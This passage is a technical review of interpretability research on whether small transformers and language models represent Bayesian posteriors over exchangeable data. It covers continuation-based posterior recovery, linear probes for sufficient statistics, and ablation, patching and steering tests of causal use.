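Aswadi and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on coins with uniformly distributed biases, sampled 1,000 continuations of 450 tosses from it, and computed the fraction of heads in each completed sequence. With no initial tosses, the fractions closely followed the uniform prior. When the sequences began with 5 heads in 32 tosses, the fractions followed the correct posterior, Beta(6, 28). Stopping at 450 tosses introduces little error here, since a perfect Bayesian predictor's fractions would have a standard deviation of 0.062 in the second case, compared with 0.064 for the exact posterior.

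The method distinguishes cases that a single forecast cannot, such as one head in two tosses and ten heads in twenty. Under a uniform prior, the final fractions of heads across continuations would have a standard deviation of about 0.22 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. The extra information comes from the forecasts the network makes along hundreds of possible continuations.

They then applied the method to networks trained on a limited number of hidden distributions, to see whether the networks memorised or generalised. In one task, balls of 12 colours were drawn from urns, so the data were exchangeable. With eight training urns, the recovered prior matched those eight, and the recovered posterior matched the result of applying Bayes' rule to them. As the number of urns grew, the posterior moved towards the one for the broad family from which the researchers had drawn the urns. With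 32 urns, a network first approximated the broad posterior and later went back to the one for the training urns. Gibson and colleagues saw the same reversal with Markov chains.

For the urns, the posteriors recovered from continuations after the first 16 balls showed the shift towards the broad family. The shift did not appear when Aswadi and colleagues made the ordinary comparison, measuring how far the networks' forecasts over the same 16 balls were from those of each ideal predictor.

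The method's results for linear regression were ambiguous. With eight training tasks, the recovered posterior was correct for familiar tasks, but for new ones it matched neither the posterior over the training tasks nor the broad one. The network may have had some third posterior, or its forecasts on these inputs may have been so far from exchangeable that the continuations did not represent a posterior at all. Aswadi and colleagues could not tell which, because they did not verify the conditions under which the method is valid and know of no practical test for them.

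The method does not strictly need full exchangeability. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), the martingale property already guarantees a latent variable, whose distribution given the data generalises the Bayesian posterior. But this distribution can be very strange, as it is for the discounting predictor with $\gamma=0.88$. Each toss this predictor generates has a weight of at least 12% in its next forecast, so its forecasts can settle only at 0 or 1. Within a few hundred tosses, nearly every continuation becomes all heads or all tails. If the initial forecast is 0.6, about 60% of continuations end in heads. The method would report that the coin is certain to be completely one-sided, even after a long, evenly mixed sequence.

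For small networks, researchers can detect such problems by comparing the result with a known posterior. They have no such posterior for a large language model on ordinary text. The drift that Falck and colleagues found is also a reason for caution. Aswadi and colleagues leave open whether their method works on these models.

### What a failure means for a probe

A model that fails these tests may still embed a useful summary of the sequence, but de Finetti's theorem no longer identifies that summary. For the discounting predictor, the two discounted totals determine every later forecast, while the plain counts of heads and tails do not. A researcher who assumed exchangeability would probe for the wrong quantity and might not notice, because the probe could still score well. For sequences of 100 tosses with uniformly distributed biases, a linear probe would recover the plain fraction with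 an $R^2$ of about 0.9 from an embedding that held only the discounted fraction at $\gamma=0.88$.

Chlon and colleagues got a similar score, 0.904, when they probed Qwen2.5-7B for the fraction of ones. A linear probe for the number of ones together with the sequence length reached an $R^2$ of 0.9998. Longer sequences tend to contain more ones, so part of that score reflects length alone. Still, an order-sensitive model can evidently have an accurate count in its internal vectors.

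Comparing sequences that contain the same tosses in different orders would be a sharper test. A probe for the plain count should return the same value for five heads then five tails as for five tails then five heads, while a probe for the discounted fraction should return 0.36 for the first order and 0.64 for the second. If the model's forecasts also differ between the two orders, the probe that tracks those forecasts is the better description of what the model uses to make them.

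Sampled continuations could also provide the probe's target. Probing studies usually compute the target posterior from the process that generated the data, but a network that has memorised eight urns has a different posterior from one that has learned the broad family. The distribution recovered from a network's continuations would reflect the prior that network uses. Aswadi and colleagues suggest relating their samples to the belief states that probes have found inside transformers, but have not yet done so.

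Small networks trained on exchangeable data may depend so little on order that the theoretical posterior remains a good target. Researchers could test this by reordering the probe's own sequences. The test is harder to interpret for topic probes on natural text, because grammar depends on word order and scrambling a document should therefore change the next-word prediction. Researchers would need to check whether the decoded topic mixture stays the same when they rearrange whole sentences or paragraphs.

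## Whether the network uses what the probe finds

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained ten-layer transformers to extract one digit of a number written in a given base. The prompt contains a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, counted from zero at the right. In base 16, for example, 255 has the digits 15 and 15, because 255 = 15 × 16 + 15. The correct answer is always

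$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D}\right\rfloor \bmod B,$$

and the networks gave it 99.83% of the time for combinations of number and base that they had not seen in training. The data are not exchangeable, but the formula names the quantities that a network might calculate on the way to its answer, so it is possible to test whether the network uses them.

A linear probe recovered $B^D$ at the token for $D$ after the first layer, with an $R^2$ of 1.00. Two layers later, another probe recovered the quotient $N/B^D$ at the same token, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. A linear fit to $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached only 0.25 and 0.50 respectively, so the probes recovered more than a linear combination of the inputs. But probes could already recover both quantities to a substantial degree before the network was trained. Training closed 98% of the remaining gap to a perfect score for $B^D$, but never more than about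 a third of it for the quotient.

Darade and Thorat tested what the output positions take from the $D$ token by replacing everything that attention carries from that token to the output with the corresponding information from a second prompt. For example, the original prompt might ask for digit 1 of 255 in base 16, and the second for the same digit in base 10. If the network used the $B^D$ stored at the $D$ token, it would divide by 10 instead of 16 and output 25 mod 16, or 9, instead of 15. When the second prompt differed only in $N$ or only in $B$, the networks gave the original answer every time. When it differed only in $D$, they gave the second prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The output positions therefore take $D$ from this token but not $B^D$, even though $B^D$ can be decoded there almost perfectly.

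Darade and Thorat searched for a small set of attention connections that preserved most of the accuracy, and found that $N$, $B$ and $D$ reach the output mostly by separate routes. They did not analyse how the output positions combine the three inputs, so those positions might still calculate $B^D$ themselves.

### Ablation, patching and steering

For a coin, most of the last layer's embedding cannot affect predictions. The forecast depends only on the difference between the head's two scores, which is a weighted sum of the 128 numbers in the embedding. Changing the embedding in any of the 127 directions perpendicular to the vector of weights does not change the forecast. Later positions cannot use those directions either, because attention in each layer takes its input from the layer below, and no layer follows the last.

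The same reasoning applies to the standard deviation that Zhang and colleagues decoded from their network for normal data. Their remarks about the loss suggest that the network's head outputs only a point forecast. If so, anything the last-layer embedding encodes about the spread beyond that forecast has no effect on the network's predictions.

In earlier layers, researchers have to intervene to find out. Let $h$ be the internal vector, $w$ the probe's weights and $u$ the unit vector in the direction of $w$. The three standard interventions are:

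| Intervention | New vector |
|---|---|
| Ablation: remove the component along $u$ | $h-(u\cdot h)\,u$ |
| Patching: take that component from another sequence's vector $h^*$ | $h+(u\cdot h^*-u\cdot h)\,u$ |
| Steering: change the decoded value by $\delta$ | $h+\delta\,w/\lVert w\rVert^2$ |

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) uses multi-dimensional ablation, which removes a whole subspace found by a probe. Ablation can produce vectors unlike any that occur naturally, so performance may drop partly because the input is unusual. Patching reduces this risk because the new component comes from a real sequence. Steering lets researchers compare the size of the effect with the size that Bayes' rule predicts, when the correct posterior is available.

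### Accurate probes that cannot steer

An intervention can also fail because the probe has found the wrong direction. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) demonstrated this on the three-state hidden Markov process from *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using the original trained network. They fitted one probe for the state probabilities by ordinary least squares, which minimises only the decoding error, and others by ridge regression, which adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. For comparison, they trained a set of directions purely to make interventions work.

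| Directions | Decoding error | Forecast error after steering or patching |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Best ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Trained on interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The least-squares probe decoded the state probabilities about 40 times more accurately than the ridge probe, but steering with it had almost no effect on the forecasts. The reason is visible in the formula for the weights. Along a principal direction where the internal vectors have variance $\sigma^2$ and covariance $c$ with the target, a probe fitted to $n$ examples has the weight

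$$\frac{c}{\sigma^2+\lambda/n}.$$

With no penalty, a direction with a variance of 5 and a covariance of 1 gets a weight of 0.2. A direction in which both are $10^{-8}$ gets a weight of 1, although the vectors hardly vary along it. If $\lambda/n$ is 0.001, the second weight falls to 0.00001 and the first barely changes.

The earlier example of an embedding with two nearly identical means has the same problem. To raise the decoded first token by 1, steering would change each coordinate by only 0.0005, which would hardly affect anything the network computes from the mean.

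Testing the probe on held-out data may not reveal the problem. On new sequences from the Markov process, the least-squares probe was still about ten times more accurate than the ridge probe. Emneby and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by trying about a dozen values and keeping the one that steered best, so part of the ridge probe's success comes from this selection. They found a similar contrast in Llama-2-7B with a probe for people's years of birth, although even the best direction there gave only partial control.

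An exact least-squares fit is useful for detecting faint traces of individual tokens, but a penalised fit is a better starting point for an intervention. Zhang and colleagues trained their probes in small steps, which act much like a penalty, so their probes might work better for steering the network than exact fits would.

### Networks with a known posterior

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained small networks on tasks with exact posteriors. In one task, each sequence has its own random one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. After seeing some of the pairs, the network predicts the output for a new input. The correct forecast gives equal probability to every output that has not yet appeared, so after 12 pairs its entropy is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. Since no input repeats, the inputs don't help predict the outputs, which behave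 like numbered balls drawn without replacement. The outputs therefore form a finitely exchangeable sequence, and the set of outputs so far is a sufficient statistic.

A second task uses hidden Markov models with five states. Every sequence comes from a new model, and a header gives its transition and emission probabilities.

The researchers compared the entropy of each forecast with that of the exact Bayesian forecast. The average difference was 0.003 bits on the matching task. On the Markov task it was 0.000075 bits for 20-step sequences, the training length, and 0.029 bits for 50-step sequences. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's comparison of architectures, where the transformer's errors are 0.007 and 0.049 bits. The researchers attribute the larger Markov error to a smaller model, yet they give the size of both models as about 2.7 million parameters.

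| Architecture | Matching error (bits) | Markov error (bits) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feedforward network | 1.85 | 0.40 | Chance |

Mamba and the LSTM both carry a state from one item to the next, but Mamba's update rule depends more flexibly on the current input. In the recall task, the network must find a cue's partner in a list of pairs. Agarwal and colleagues infer that the LSTM can accumulate evidence about a fixed hidden quantity but cannot track a changing one or look up an item by its content, at least under their training procedure. For exchangeable data, the matching column matters most. The LSTM did about as well as the transformer there, so attention isn't necessary for this kind of inference.

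The paper's causal evidence comes from removing parts of the trained transformer. Removing any one layer raised the entropy error on the matching task more than tenfold, and one attention head in the first layer mattered far more than any other. This shows that these parts contribute to accurate forecasts, but it doesn't test whether the network uses the posterior that a probe decodes. A tenfold increase would also raise the error only from 0.003 to 0.03 bits, which is small compared with the initial uncertainty of 4.3 bits.

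The evidence for the proposed explanation of what each part of the network does is correlational. In the first layer, the key vectors for different inputs are nearly perpendicular, and Agarwal and colleagues interpret them as axes for the competing hypotheses. In the last layers, attention outputs lie along a curve ordered by the entropy of the posterior, and linear probes can estimate that entropy. These observations don't establish that the network uses the axes or the curve as the explanation suggests.

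In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), the same researchers, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, tested a similar entropy direction in a pretrained model, Pythia-410M. Removing this direction disrupted the arrangement of the internal vectors by uncertainty, whereas removing random directions did not. But the model's Bayesian-like behaviour did not deteriorate in proportion. They conclude that the direction is a readout of uncertainty and that the computation does not all pass through it. Because they intervened in only one layer at a time, information elsewhere in the network may also have compensated for the loss.

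### A belief that moves two forecasts

Stronger causal evidence comes from a task that closely resembles the coin game. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, trained 45 transformers with about 4,000 parameters each. The data consist of groups of three tokens, one for a cause and two for its effects, in random order. Each token is either positive or negative, and each effect matches the cause with probability $p$. If the two effects come first, predicting the cause is like working out from two tosses which of two coins, with biases $p$ and $1-p$, someone picked.

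Each observation multiplies or divides the odds by a fixed factor, as with the coins with biases of 1/3 and 2/3. Here the factor is $p/(1-p)$. With $\lambda=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the log-odds are $\lambda$ after one positive effect, $2\lambda$ after two, and 0 after one positive and one negative effect.

Each of the three contexts had its own tokens and its own value of $p$. In one of them, the researchers never trained the network to predict the cause after both effects. This context was only partly new, since the network had learned its tokens from the other predictions. The forecasts for the withheld cases were much better than a random baseline but too cautious, with log-odds below $2\lambda$ when the effects agreed.

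Attention in these networks approximately averages the vectors of the tokens seen so far. The average of two positive effects is no more positive than one, so the "belief coordinate" after attention has only three values (positive, neutral and negative), which give the direction of the evidence but not the amount.

The final normalisation step determines the amount. Each token's vector also has a component identifying the variable it describes, and averaging these components for two different variables shortens the vector. Normalisation divides by the vector's length, so the same belief affects the output more after two effects than after one. In the partly new context the vector shrank only 67% as much, which explains the cautious forecasts.

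To test whether the network uses the coordinate as a belief about the cause, Mohammadpour and Franke added various amounts to it just after attention. A change in this belief should move the forecasts for both the cause and the effect that has not yet appeared. If the network gives a positive cause probability $b$, the missing effect should be positive with probability

$$pb+(1-p)(1-b).$$

For $p=0.8$, raising $b$ from 0.5 to 0.8 should therefore raise the forecast for the effect from 0.5 to 0.68. The two forecasts followed this relation closely over the range tested, including in the partly new contexts. The same change to the coordinate also moved the forecast for the cause more after two effects than after one, and the ratio between the two shifts was about what is expected from normalisation.

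The claim that the networks use this coordinate thus rests on intervention. The researchers also intervened, by patching each layer's output, to show that only one of the two attention layers combines the evidence. Their account of how the token vectors encode causes and effects is correlational. They explain the cautious forecasts by breaking down the network's arithmetic, but they did not test this explanation by correcting the vector's size.

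### Separating the belief from the forecast

An intervention on a posterior can succeed simply because it changes the forecast. With two coins, every change in the posterior also changes the forecast, so we can't separate their effects using the next prediction alone. The same problem arises in *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), which patches a transformer's beliefs about interacting agents with those from another sequence. The resulting forecasts are almost as close to the exact Bayesian ones as the unpatched network's are, and partial patches produce intermediate forecasts. This is good evidence that the network uses the patched subspace, but a subspace that contained only the next forecast would give the same result.

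*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) addresses this problem in pretrained models with a control that steers the belief in directions that leave the next-token forecast unchanged. It finds that these directions still have a privileged effect on the models' internal representations.

The earlier example with three distributions would allow such a control on exchangeable data. The histories a, a and b, c lead to the same next-letter forecast but different posteriors. Suppose the network has read a, a, and a researcher replaces its summary with the one from b, c. The next-letter forecast should stay the same. If the next letter is then b, the probability of another b should be 1/4, rather than the 5/12 expected without the replacement.

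Researchers would need to patch a layer that later positions can attend to. Even then, the forecast at those positions might not change, because a transformer can recompute the posterior from the original letters. An unchanged forecast would show that later positions don't rely on the stored summary, but the network could still have a posterior.

### Walks to a fixed endpoint

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) compares the information needed to predict the next step with the information needed to predict the whole future. A walker moves one square at a time on a grid and must reach a given endpoint after 20 moves. All permitted paths to that endpoint are equally likely, and the network predicts each move from those before it, within a window of eight.

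With one endpoint and no obstacles, the moves are finitely exchangeable, because reordering them leaves the endpoint unchanged. The connection with urns is exact. Let $u=x+y$ and $v=x-y$, so that every move raises or lowers each of $u$ and $v$ by 1. To return to the start after 20 moves, $u$ must rise ten times and fall ten times, like an urn with ten red and ten black balls. After $s$ rises in $t$ moves, the probability of another rise is

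$$\frac{10-s}{20-t}.$$

The same holds independently for $v$. Obstacles break exchangeability, because moving up and then right may be allowed when moving right and then up would hit an obstacle.

The walker's position and the number of moves so far are enough to predict all future moves in every version of the task. Predicting only the next move can require less information. In the version with obstacles, for example, a walker at (0, 0), (2, 0) or (−2, 0) can only go up or down, with the same probabilities at all three points, but the distribution of its later moves depends on which point it is at.

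Just after attention, the transformers' internal vectors were close to a linear function of $x/t$, $y/t$ and $\log t$, which explained 86–99% of the variation in the vectors. This is a stronger result than decoding the three numbers from the vectors, because it leaves little variation that could hold a copy of the individual moves. According to the paper, the 2025 article by Zhang and colleagues includes a similar test, in which a nonlinear model reconstructs embeddings from sufficient statistics.

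Attention produces the summary by giving nearly equal weight to all the moves. Averaging their direction vectors yields the average displacement, and averaging their position vectors yields a code for the time. The feedforward layer then turns this summary into the distribution of the next move. Networks trained on different versions of the task therefore had similar vectors after attention but much less similar ones after the feedforward layer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between a network trained with one free endpoint and another trained with obstacles fell from 0.82 after attention to 0.43 after the feedforward layer.

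The main text reports no intervention, but part of the question can be answered from the architecture of the one-layer networks. Later positions attend only to the input vectors, so the summary at move $t$ can affect only the forecast at move $t$. That forecast is the same at (0, 0) and (2, 0), so the network does not need to distinguish between them. The summaries still differ as a byproduct of averaging the moves.

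The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks, which reached the same loss. Probes recovered position and time from their hidden states, but the states mixed this information with other variation, and the networks had no separate stage for it.

In theory, a recurrent network needs the full summary more than a transformer does. Its hidden state determines the next forecast and, together with the next item, the next hidden state. If all its forecasts are exact, the state therefore determines the probability of every possible continuation, which makes it predictive sufficient in the strong sense. Exact forecasts do not guarantee this for transformer embeddings. Even a sufficient state may not represent the statistic separately from other information, as the grid networks show.

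### The choice of layer and target

The last layer, which Zhang and colleagues probed by default, is the least informative place to look for a posterior that goes beyond the forecast. A better place is just after the attention step that combines the items. This also fits two other findings: Ray and colleagues found extra belief information after the third of four blocks, and Yan and colleagues found that task directions merged in the last layers.

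The target should match the form in which attention is likely to produce the summary. For a coin, this is the fraction of heads together with the sequence length, and not the posterior mean or variance. The log-odds on the two coins with biases $p$ and $1-p$ are

$$(h-t)\,\lambda=n\cdot\frac{h-t}{n}\cdot\lambda,$$

which multiplies the average evidence by the number of tosses $n$. A linear probe can add the two quantities but cannot multiply them. It could therefore fail to recover the log-odds just after attention in a network whose later layers carry out the multiplication correctly, as the normalisation step does in Mohammadpour and Franke's networks. Probing the two quantities separately would avoid this mistake.

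### Interventions on conjugate data

No published experiment appears to have changed a decoded sufficient statistic in a small transformer trained on the preprint's coin, waiting-time or normal data and compared the effect with Bayes' rule. Yan and colleagues came close with loaded dice when they suppressed directions that carry information about the rolls. This removed most of the benefit of context for new dice, but they did not change the counts by a known amount.

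The closest test in a pretrained model is by Chlon and colleagues, who patched Qwen2.5-7B on sequences of 0s and 1s. They fitted a four-dimensional subspace to the differences between the internal vectors of paired sequences with different counts. In separate pairs, they then copied this part of the vector from one sequence to the other and measured how far the forecast moved towards the first sequence's forecast. In layer 24 it moved 88% of the way, compared with 89% when they copied the entire vector. Copying a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect.

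They present this as evidence that the model uses the decoded counts. But the subspace does not come from the probe that decoded them, and a layer so near the output may already contain the forecast. Patching between sequences with different counts but the same forecast, such as one head in two tosses and ten in twenty, would help to show whether the subspace contains the counts or only the forecast. If it contained only the forecast, patching it would change nothing, even after further tosses. If it contained the counts and later positions used them, patching it would change how much one more head moved the forecast.

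Steering would give a more exact test in a small network trained on the Beta(2, 8) coin. After 3 heads in 10 tosses, adding two heads to the decoded count should raise the forecast from 0.25 to 0.35. After 10 heads in 40 tosses, the same change should raise it only from 0.24 to 0.28. For the normal data, raising the decoded sum of squares while keeping the sum fixed should widen the forecast distribution without moving its centre. If a network was trained only to predict the mean, its forecast should not change, even if a probe recovers the sum of squares accurately.
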